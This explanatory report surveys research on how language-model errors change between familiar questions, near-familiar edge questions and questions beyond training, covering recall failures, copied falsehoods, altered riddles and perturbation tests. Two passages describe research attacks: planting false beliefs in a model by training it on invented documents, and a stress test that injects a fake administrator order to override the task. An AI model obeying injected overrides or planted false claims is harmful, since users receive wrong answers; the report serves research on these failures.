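# How AI errors change in kind when questions go beyond what a model learned in training

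## What does it mean for a question to lie beyond a model's training knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They answer questions on almost any subject, and some of their answers are false. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination, and most of their measurements only count hallucinations. These counts don't show whether a model makes the same kinds of errors about well-documented facts as about things its training text never contained. Anyone who treats a model's record on ordinary questions as evidence of how it will behave on new ones is assuming that it does.

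### How a model comes to hold knowledge

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, so that it predicts the text better. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes the model as learning the distribution of language in that text, meaning how likely each continuation is. Facts enter the weights because they make some continuations more likely than others, not because developers add them one at a time. In the second stage, finetuning, developers train the model further on instructions and human preferences. This turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, and developers also use it to train models to decline some questions.

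Parametric knowledge is what a model's weights hold once training ends. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, distinguishes it from contextual knowledge, the material that a user or a search tool supplies with the question. The weights don't preserve everything in the training text. Noever and McKee (2026), in *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, compare the size of the training text with the size of the model for one small model, Qwen2.5-14B. Its developers trained it on 18 trillion tokens (short words or parts of words), roughly 70 terabytes of text, and a compressed copy of the model fits in a 9-gigabyte file. The text is about 8,000 times larger than the file, so the weights cannot store most of it word for word.

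A model can also fail to produce an answer it has stored. Earlier researchers located individual facts in particular layers of a model and edited them there. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) points out that this work does not explain how a model retrieves a stored fact when asked an ordinary question.

Updating a model's weights is expensive and can damage what the model learned before. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason major updates are rare and developers release most models with a knowledge cutoff, a date after which no new information enters the weights. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for its November 2026 line-up.

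### Familiar questions, edge questions and questions beyond

"Which two metals make bronze?" is a familiar question. The fact turns up in countless texts, and so does the form of the question.

An edge question resembles a familiar one but differs in a detail that changes the right answer. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) give an example from geometry in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*. A model had to count the regions into which a set of planes divides space. A textbook formula gives the maximum number when the planes are in "general position", with no parallels and no special coincidences in how they meet. These planes were not in general position, but the model applied the formula anyway and its count was far too high.

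A question lies beyond a model's knowledge when the training data did not contain its answer. For example, a model whose training text ends in 2023 cannot have learned that the actor Adan Canto died on 8 January 2024. The boundary between questions within and beyond a model's knowledge is not sharp, and some researchers replace it with a continuous score of how unfamiliar a question is.

A question can lie beyond a model's training knowledge in more than one way. Some facts appear too rarely in the training data. A person's name doesn't predict their birthday, so a model can only memorise it, and a single mention is seldom enough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* derives a lower bound on errors from this: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Those facts are effectively missing from the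 model's weights even though they were in its training data. Other facts are too recent to be in the data, such as Canto's death.

Some questions are about things that someone made up. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) includes 1,500 requests to describe a famous meeting between two people whose lives never overlapped, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. No amount of extra training data would supply an answer, and the right response is to reject the question.

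Finally, there are questions whose answer nobody knows, such as open problems in mathematics. A model can still work out an answer it has not stored, and in 2026 models solved famous open problems. These results call for revising the general belief in 2024 that models hold no knowledge beyond what humans know. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) stated that belief but allowed for outliers that no one had studied.

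A false answer does not by itself show whether the question lay beyond the model's training knowledge. Ravichander and colleagues traced false statements back to large public collections of training text and sorted them by what they found there: the correct fact, an incorrect one (or a fact taken out of context), or neither. When a model's answer gave the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text. When the answer included imports of software packages that do not exist, the false names were often in the text too. The study's error counts are out of date, since GPT-4 and Llama 3 were among the newest models it tested. Its sorting method is still useful because it separates errors that look identical to a reader.

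### Error rate and error profile

Two quantities separately describe how often a model errs and what kinds of errors it makes. The error rate, P(error | zone), is the probability that an answer is wrong in a given zone. The error profile, P(kind | error, zone), is the probability of each kind of error among the wrong answers in that zone. Multiplying the error rate by the probability of one kind of error gives the share of all questions in the zone that end in that kind of error.

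Suppose a model answers 100 questions in each of two zones and gets 20 wrong in both. The numbers here are made up.

| | Familiar questions | Questions beyond the model's knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong detail in a mostly right answer | 14 | 3 |
| Question misread | 4 | 3 |
| Fabrication | 2 | 14 |
| Total wrong, out of 100 | 20 | 20 |

The error rate is 0.2 in both zones, but fabrications make up 10% of the errors in the first and 70% in the second. A user therefore sees 2 fabrications per hundred questions in the first zone and 14 in the second. A test that reports only accuracy would make the two zones look equally safe.

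A rise in fabrications on hard questions also doesn't prove that the error profile has shifted. If the error rate tripled from 20 to 60 per hundred questions and the profile stayed the same, fabrications would triple too, from 2 to 6 per hundred questions. A shift toward fabrication would raise the share of errors that are fabrications, which in this example stays at 10%.

Two recent projects try to measure the kind of error separately. For ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues sampled about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets. A language model compared each wrong answer with a reference and, where available, with other models' correct answers, then labeled the first major mistake. Grouping the labels produced 17 categories. Across all the sampled failures, the most common error was leaving out something the task required (about 16%), followed by misreading the specification (11.5%);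 logical errors made up 9% and factual errors about 6%. On three demanding exam-style datasets, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, logical errors rose to 35% and computation errors to 22%, while factual errors fell to 3%.

So the mix of errors does change with the task. Much of that change must come from subject matter, though, because mathematics problems offer more chances to miscalculate than requests for a summary do. ErrorAtlas does not sort questions by their distance from training, and its labels can change with the wording of the judging model's instructions. When the researchers reworded those instructions and checked 100 of the resulting pairs of labels by hand, the two labels referred to different errors in a quarter of the pairs.

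Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, measures how severe models' errors are. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and had other models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (a major fabrication, such as an invented court case). Qwen3-Next-80B and Mistral-Medium-3 both erred on about 59% of questions. Over a million questions, however, Qwen would make about 56,000 errors at severity 2 (such as a wrong year for a major event) or worse, and Mistral about 161,000. That gap may be smaller in reality, because the judging models were often too harsh at severity 2. A hand check found that 15% to 55% of their verdicts at that level were too harsh, depending on the model. At severity 3 or worse, where the whole answer rests on a false claim, the counts are about 3,300 for Qwen and 7,600 for Mistral.

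Three human raters then sorted 519 of the scored answers by mechanism. Among the mildest errors, 71% were retrieval mistakes, such as a wrong date or middle name, and none were fabrications. Among the severe errors, 14% were retrieval mistakes and 39% were fabrications. Part of this shift is built into the scale, which defines its top two steps as fabrication, so the 39% is not a purely empirical finding. The definition may not explain all of the shift, because the severe group starts at 2.0, well below those steps.

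A less prominent result in the same paper is evidence against the idea that harder questions bring worse kinds of error. For each model, Wang fitted a slope for how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises, once on easy questions and once on hard ones. The average slopes were nearly equal, 0.92 and 0.96, and the models split almost evenly on which was steeper. Hard questions raised the error rate at every level of severity but left the severity profile mostly unchanged. However, difficulty is a poor measure of distance from training. Wang's hard questions include traps and multi-step lookups, and a model may well have learned every fact needed to answer them.

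### Why the edge is hard to find

Sorting errors by zone requires knowing where a model's knowledge stops, and no developer publishes this information. The boundary is specific to each model. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, searched for it separately in three small models. They had a stronger model generate question after question and measured how widely each target model spread its probability over possible words. They counted a narrow spread as inside the boundary and a wide one as outside. They had to choose the threshold between the two, and a different threshold would have put the boundary in a different place.

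Search can also extend a model's knowledge beyond its training, for example by supplying yesterday's news. But models often ignore supplied text that conflicts with what they learned in training, as Augenstein notes. A model may also never search, because nothing in the question looks recent. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. That figure had become the European Union's limit in February 2024, after the model's probable cutoff. The model answered from older and laxer American thresholds and expressed no doubt.

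A model's cutoff date is an ambiguous marker because it can mean more than one thing. Anthropic's *Models overview*, in an edition from earlier in 2026, gives two dates per model: the end of the training data, and an often earlier "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the training data ends in July 2025 and the reliable cutoff is February 2025. Such gaps exist partly because people take time to write about events online, and old pages stay up for years. *Dated Data* (2024) found that web archives collected on a given date contain much older material, and that imperfect removal of duplicates lets old versions of a text pile up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff, so the only firm upper bound is its release date.

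Pęzik and colleagues measured the drop directly. They had a language model write about 8,400 questions from news reports of 2021 to 2025, checked these by hand, and kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered accurately before the event. The same language model graded the answers from 0 to 2. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 until November 2024, the cutoff its developer declares, and then fell steeply. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell in two steps, from 1.25 to 0.93 in early 2023 and to 0.05 at the end of 2024. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped in September 2023, ten months before its declared cutoff. After their last drops, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time, as the instructions allowed, while GPT-OSS-120B declined 32% of the time and otherwise mostly guessed, with an average score of 0.19.

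Noever and McKee's main result seems at first to conflict with that collapse. They tested Qwen2.5-14B on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, broadcast between 1984 and 2025. The model answered 67.0% of all the clues correctly, and 65.0% of the 8,950 that aired after its training cutoff. Accuracy varied far more by type of clue than by date. It was 88% on science clues and 58% on wordplay.

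Whether a question lies beyond a model's knowledge depends on the age and rarity of the fact it requires, and the date someone asked it is a poor guide to either. Noever and McKee take the two-point gap as evidence that the model generalises beyond the distribution it learned from. The model cannot have memorised the wording of the late clues, because they did not yet exist when it was trained. But most of them probably asked familiar questions in new words, since quiz writers in 2025 still ask mainly about subjects such as rivers, chemistry and past kings, which the training text already covered. Every question in *LLMLagBench* about an event after the cutoff, however, needed a new fact. (Noever and McKee also ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the late clues, but that comparison does not test the point, because Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page gives January 2026 as the end of its training data.)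 Their study also counted wrong answers without sorting them by kind, so the two-point gap concerns only the error rate.

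## How do models get things wrong that they have learned?

When the strongest recent models get a familiar question wrong, the cause is more often a recall failure than a gap in what they learned. The model stores the fact but doesn't produce it when asked. Other wrong answers repeat false statements that the model learned from its training text alongside true ones. In both cases the right answer is available to the model, so these errors differ in kind from errors about things the training data never contained.

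### How to tell a stored fact from a missing one

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate facts that a model lacks (the empty shelves) from facts that it stores but can't recall (the lost keys). They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training data, and wrote ten questions about each. They asked each of 13 models every question eight times. The newest models were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

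The researchers tested whether a model stores a fact by recreating the context in which it would have learned that fact. For example, the Wikipedia article on the Scottish band Love and Money says that three former members of the band Friends Again founded it with bassist Bobby Paterson. The model received the text up to the word "bassist" and had to continue with his name. Chatbots don't always continue a text in the expected way, so a second version of the test gave the same passage and then asked for the bassist's name. The researchers counted a fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right in either version. They switched off thinking, the text a model writes for itself before it answers, so that the model could not work out the name from other facts.

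Then the researchers took the passage away and asked four ordinary questions. Two gave the band and asked for the bassist, and two gave the bassist and asked for the band. They counted a model as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. The model answered both with and without thinking, and the researchers used the combined results to assign each fact to one of five profiles.

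| Profile | What the model does | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct recall | Stores the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Stores the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Stores the fact but does not know it even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | Neither stores nor knows the fact | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
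| Inference without encoding | Fails the storage test but knows the fact with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But when they answered without thinking, they could not recall 26% to 34% of the facts even though they had stored them. With thinking, that share fell to 11% to 12%.

Stronger models fail less often, and a larger share of their failures are recall failures, in which the fact is in the weights but the model doesn't recall it. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the study, failed on almost every fact, and only 13% of those failures were recall failures. The share was 58% for Gemma 3 27B and 87% for Gemini 3 Pro.

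Part of the gap between storing and knowing comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A user who asks one question in the usual direction will see fewer failures than the headline figures suggest. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 83% of the facts it stored. The passage may also have helped a model guess a name it had not stored, although the researchers tried to leave out facts that were easy to guess. Wikipedia is a favourable case, so the result does not show that models store 95% of what is in medical journals, for example.

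### Why rare facts and reversed questions are harder

Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages in their study, with popular facts, from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. But of the facts it stored, it directly recalled only 63% of the rare ones, compared with 85% of the popular ones.

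This seems to contradict the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model has effectively not learned a fact that appears only once in its training text. Both can be true. These facts are rare compared with others on Wikipedia, but even a little-read page probably appears several times in the training text, in copies and quotations.

Reversed questions are hard because models learn by predicting what comes next. Training on the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club" makes "the Boardwalk" more likely after a mention of Oasis, but does much less to make "Oasis" more likely after a mention of the Boardwalk. Researchers call this weakness the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when questions followed the original order and 74% when they reversed it.

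In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models link the two names in both directions and only fail to produce the answer. A simpler explanation is that once "Oasis" is on the list of options, the model can check it in the forward direction, by recalling where Oasis first played. Either way, the model has what it needs to pick the right answer but fails to give it when the question is open-ended.

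The researchers wrote each question once in words close to Wikipedia's and once as a user might put it. They found no significant difference between the two versions in any of 104 statistical comparisons. So recall depends much more on how well known a fact is and on the direction of the question than on vocabulary.

### Why thinking helps with questions that need no reasoning

Thinking before answering raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular facts by 11. It also cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from nine points to two. These gains need explaining, because recalling a fact, such as the name of a band's bassist, requires no logical steps.

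Thinking seems to help models recall facts they have stored, rather than deduce them from other facts. In models trained to think, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts they did not store. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to deduce it. Calderon and colleagues also ruled out lucky guesses from more varied answers as the main cause of the improvement in these models, because thinking made their answers more consistent. Answers from the Gemma models, which had no such training and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

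In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two ways that thinking helps a model recall a stored fact. One is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The filler contains no information, but each extra word gives the model another round of computation before it answers. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more filler made the results worse, and no amount of it fully matched real thinking.

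The other way is to recall related facts first. With thinking switched off, the model said the tenth king of Nepal was "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that revealed the answer from that list and gave the model the remaining facts with thinking off. It again named Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

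This method is risky because the model may recall the related facts wrongly. On the hard questions, 41% of the model's final answers were right when all the facts in its thinking were correct, compared with 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so Gekhman and colleagues also compared repeated attempts at the same question. A smaller gap remained, so one recall failure can lead to another.

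### Wrong answers with and without knowledge

A model can also answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the surrounding text changes. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases by sorting errors according to whether the model has the knowledge and how certain it is of its wrong answer. The table applies the paper's four categories to one of its questions, "What is the national animal of Greenland?", whose correct answer is the polar bear. The probabilities are made up.

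| | High certainty | Low certainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Has the knowledge** | *Certainty misalignment:* the model said "polar bear" in six tests out of six, but now says "Arctic fox" with a probability of 95% | *Hesitation:* the model said "polar bear" in six tests out of six, but now says "Arctic fox" with a probability of 30% |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | *Uninformed guess:* the model never said "polar bear" in six tests, and now says "Arctic fox" with a probability of 95% | *Informed hedging:* the model never said "polar bear" in six tests, and now says "Arctic fox" with a probability of 30% |

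The user reads "Arctic fox" in all four cells. Only the model's other answers and its internal probabilities show which kind of error it made.

Simhi and colleagues tested for knowledge by collecting six answers from each model to every question, one by always taking the most likely next word and five by sampling with some randomness. Six correct answers counted as knowledge, and no correct answers counted as a lack of it. They set aside the questions in between, fewer than 6% of the total. The three main models were Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all small and open. Each model got all six answers right on about two thirds of the trivia questions in TriviaQA and about a third of the general factual questions in Natural Questions.

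The researchers then asked the models the known questions again, with different text before them. Some prompts imitated a hesitant user, one contained typing errors and a story about a student who only needs to pass a test, and others asked for accuracy. The models now got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong. Llama switched from "polar bear" to "Arctic fox" after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate. After a similar instruction, Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Even when the models knew the same answers, they mostly got different questions wrong.

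### Steering as a check on the sorting

Six correct answers are good evidence of knowledge, but six wrong ones are weaker evidence of ignorance. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked their sorting with steering, a technique that changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. They averaged the activations behind correct answers (*F*) and those behind wrong answers (*H*), and added the difference to the model's current activations (*E*) while it was answering:

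*E*′ = *E* + *α*(*F* − *H*)

The number *α* sets the strength of the steering. The formula moves the model toward the state in which it usually answers correctly, but adds no information about Greenland. Steering should therefore correct an error only if the model already contains the right answer.

The results mostly fit that prediction. Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors models made despite having the knowledge, and less than 8% of those they made without it. It worked better on the first group in every model and prompt setting tested on TriviaQA. That is good evidence that the two groups of errors have different causes. The results are much weaker support for steering as a remedy, since even in the best case it left nearly four fifths of the first group uncorrected.

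The effect on errors without knowledge may be small because the six tests all put a question to the model, so a fact that the model stores but no question brings out would count as missing. Calderon and colleagues would call this a recall failure. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that models can store facts they consistently fail to produce, so their "lacks the knowledge" row probably includes some recall failures.

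### Confident errors despite knowledge

Models often give a wrong answer with high certainty even when they have learned the right one. Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first word, the gap between that probability and that of the next most likely word, and how much the meaning varied when the model answered repeatedly. High certainty accompanied 9% to 43% of the errors models made despite having learned the right answer, depending on the model, the question set and the measure.

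That range is a share of errors, not of all answers. If a model gets 10% of its known questions wrong, confident errors make up roughly 1% to 4% of its answers to those questions. They still matter because a safeguard that relies on detecting hesitation will miss them. On Natural Questions, they also recurred across different sets of prompts, overlapping two to five times as much as random samples of errors did, so they are not just noise in the certainty scores.

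Further training to follow instructions seemed to make models more certain of their errors. About 20% of errors in the basic version of Mistral had a first-word probability of at least 0.5, while in the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The larger Gemma 2 27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9B version. But these are all small models by current standards, and the researchers provoked the errors on purpose, so the percentages should not be read as rates for models people use in late 2026.

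### Errors copied from the training text

A model can also be wrong because it learned errors from its training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that any large body of text contains errors and half-truths, which probably raise a model's error rate. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for errors that models copy from people, and predicted that making models larger was unlikely to remove them on its own.

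In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced one such error, the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", to its source. The phrase first arose when scanning software joined words from two neighbouring columns in papers from the 1950s. It reappeared in Iranian papers, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. When Snoswell and colleagues gave models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely completions all gave the phrase. The error persisted in the later models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

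Copied errors like this are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same form. Fang and Tang (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, asked seven older models each question seven times and looked for wrong answers that were the same every time. These tended to be more common in the more accurate models. But repetition does not prove that a model copied the error, because a model could also make the same guess every time.

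Researchers can study copied errors with a known source by planting them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated a false claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One such claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained models used the planted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. Most of the claims persisted when the model was warned that it had just learned something false, and when another model argued against them in a four-turn debate.

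Thinking helps models recall many stored facts, but it did little to correct six falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to think. They had it think for up to 1,200 tokens, and no method of making it think longer consistently weakened the planted falsehoods. In one attempt, the model mentioned the correct temperature, 350°F, as common advice but still chose 450°F. More recall can't fix this kind of error, because the model also has to judge which of two stored claims is true.

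The experiment used forty thousand documents to support one falsehood, far more than most natural errors get, so it shows how firmly a copied error can hold, not how firmly a typical one does. Planted facts also held much less firmly when they contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square) used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated it.

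## What goes wrong when a question looks familiar but is not?

When a new question closely resembles one from the training text, a model often answers the old one instead. This is the typical edge error. The answer reads well and would be correct for the familiar question, so readers can easily miss the error unless they check the answer against the wording of the new question. This error differs from a recall failure, in which the model doesn't produce an answer it has stored.

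### A riddle with its trick removed

In a well-known riddle, two fathers and two sons go fishing and catch three fish, yet they get one each. Two fathers and two sons sound like four people, but three fish at one each means there are only three. One must be both a father and a son, so the group is a grandfather, his son and his grandson.

If the three fish become four, only one of the riddle's forty words changes, but there is no longer a puzzle, because two fathers and two sons can simply be four people with one fish each. A model that learned the original may still answer "grandfather, father and son", which is wrong because three people with one fish each would leave one fish over.

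Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, gave nine models 30 popular riddles and 30 altered versions like this one, ten times each. They also gave 100 people six of the questions each. The models averaged 84.9% on the popular riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones, while people averaged 50.5% on the popular riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The table shows five of the models and the share of the popular riddles that each could complete almost word for word from the first 40% of the text.

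| | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Real riddles completed from memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 43% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 57% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 50% | 10% |

In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model responded as if the removed trick were still there. These errors made up about 45 of every 100 answers to the altered riddles, counting both right and wrong answers.

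Memory seems to be a large part of the cause. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model could reproduce a riddle, its odds of answering correctly rose by 43% on the original and fell by 24% on the altered version. A general weakness at reasoning would have lowered the odds on both. But memory doesn't make the error inevitable, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and made far fewer errors.

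### How a familiar name switches off "I can't answer"

The riddle experiment looked only at models' answers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a similar error inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model then available to the public. They used circuit tracing, which follows how a model's internal features influence one another on the way to an answer. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to something recognisable, such as a particular person or the idea of not knowing.

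This model declines to answer by default. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active unless something, such as recognising a name, suppresses them. In an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the name Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress the refusal, and the model answers. An unfamiliar name doesn't activate them, so the model declines.

The switch responds to the name in a question, even when the model doesn't know the fact being asked for. Suppose a user asks for the title of a minor paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and the model never learned that title. Karpathy's name is familiar enough to activate the known-entity features, which suppress the refusal, so the model produces a plausible title instead. It would probably have declined to answer the same question about an unknown researcher.

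The evidence for this mechanism is good, but it comes from one model. According to *Seven Mental*, a set of online notes on the paper, the researchers confirmed their findings by suppressing or injecting features and watching the model's behaviour change. The notes also report that the method produced a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts. Other models may not decline by default. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, mostly guessed when asked about events after its cutoff.

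The mechanism doesn't directly explain the errors on altered riddles either, because those riddles have answers and the model has no reason to decline. In both errors, recognising something familiar triggers a response that the question's details don't support.

### Which changes to a question cause errors?

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested which changes to a question cause errors. Golsefid had a language model write altered versions of 100 grade-school mathematics problems, and 4,473 versions remained after automatic checks. The alterations fall into seven families. Six leave the right answer unchanged, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable.

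Golsefid summarised each model's results in a score called stability, which gives more weight to answers where the text changed more:

stability = Σ (correctness × size of change) / Σ (size of change)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The size of the change runs from 0 (identical text) to 1 (nothing in common). The table gives the stability scores for the first six families. The top row shows plain accuracy on the unchanged problems.

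| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Rewording | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| New layout, same words | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Padding on the same topic | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
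| Conflicting instructions | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The first five changes hardly affected the two stronger models, so unfamiliar wording on its own causes few errors in a capable model. Calderon and colleagues likewise found that rewording made no significant difference to recall.

Conflicting instructions lowered every model's score. These instructions had five levels of force, from a mild suggestion to a fake administrator's order to override the task. The accuracy of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell below 80% of its normal level only with the most forceful of these, while GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell that far at the second level, a hint to use the wrong operation.

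The seventh family contains five kinds of unanswerable question. The examples below are made up. Scores run from 0, for a confident answer, to 1, for a response that clearly points out the problem.

| Kind | Example | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing information | A baker makes some loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many is that in all? | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Fabricated evidence | A baker makes 12 loaves in the morning and, in the afternoon, the number given in the Hartwell Bread Report (which does not exist). How many is that in all? | 0.78 to 0.90 |
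| Value not yet knowable | How many loaves will the baker sell on the first Monday of 2050? | 0.36 to 0.74 |
| Fabricated entity | A baker trades 12 loaves for florbs at the usual rate. How many florbs is that? | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| Impossible premise | A baker makes 12 loaves an hour for all 30 hours of Monday. How many is that? | 0.07 to 0.08 for three models, 0.47 for Phi-4-mini |

The models almost always detected a missing number, perhaps because the calculation can't go ahead without it. With an impossible premise the calculation still works, and the models did it and returned a number, which would be 360 loaves in the made-up example. Golsefid had instructed them not to answer if the scenario was impossible and to explain why instead. This looks like the same error as with the riddles. The models may treat the text as an ordinary school problem because it has the form of one, but Golsefid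 did not test that explanation.

More capable models did not handle impossible premises better. The reasoning model o4-mini did no better than GPT-4o mini, and Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary problems, did best. Golsefid used GPT-4o mini to grade all the responses to unanswerable questions, including its own, and did not compare its grades with human judgements. The gap between 0.9 for missing information and less than 0.1 for impossible premises is probably too wide for grading errors to explain, but the smaller differences may not be reliable.

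### Easy questions that a model must get right every time

All four of Golsefid's models are well behind the best of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models from several leading companies on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

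The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of questions, their average fell to 86%. The best of them reached 92.4%. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Part of that drop to 86% is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes errors at random will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The drop therefore doesn't prove that small changes to a question confuse the best models, but it does show that a user who relies on a model for the same easy task many times will meet errors that a single test would probably miss. With repeated tries, the five best models found a right answer in every family, so these errors don't come from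 a lack of ability.

Across all the models, 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception. Extra thinking helped much less with these questions than with text. Many of the visual errors are probably plain misreadings of a picture, such as miscounting the mugs, rather than edge errors, but edge errors can also occur with pictures. Fascendini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tomer Ullman showed models two lines of different lengths, arranged as in a famous optical illusion that makes equal lines look unequal. The models still reported an illusion.

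### Are these errors only a product of trick questions?

One objection is that researchers find these errors because they go looking for them. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their error rates are higher than a random sample of easy questions would give. Some altered puzzles are also strange. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed 25 classic puzzles into 149 new ones. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot day in heavy rain, without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The river is frozen in the original puzzle, but in the new version the intended answer seems to be that the dog is bald. Getting this wrong is not much evidence of a weakness in a model.

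The objection is right about error rates, because none of these tests measures how often edge errors occur in ordinary use. It is weaker at explaining why the errors take the form they do. The altered riddles contain no trick, and people found them easier than the originals. Fascendini and colleagues also accepted unexpected answers that were logically possible. In another riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday. A model that still said the horse was called Sunday was given the point as long as the cowboy left on a Monday, because the story is possible either way.

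The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the researchers left out answers from participants who already knew a riddle. The rest solved only half of the original riddles, so most of them had no memorised answer to mislead them. People who knew all 30 riddles by heart might make the same errors as the models.

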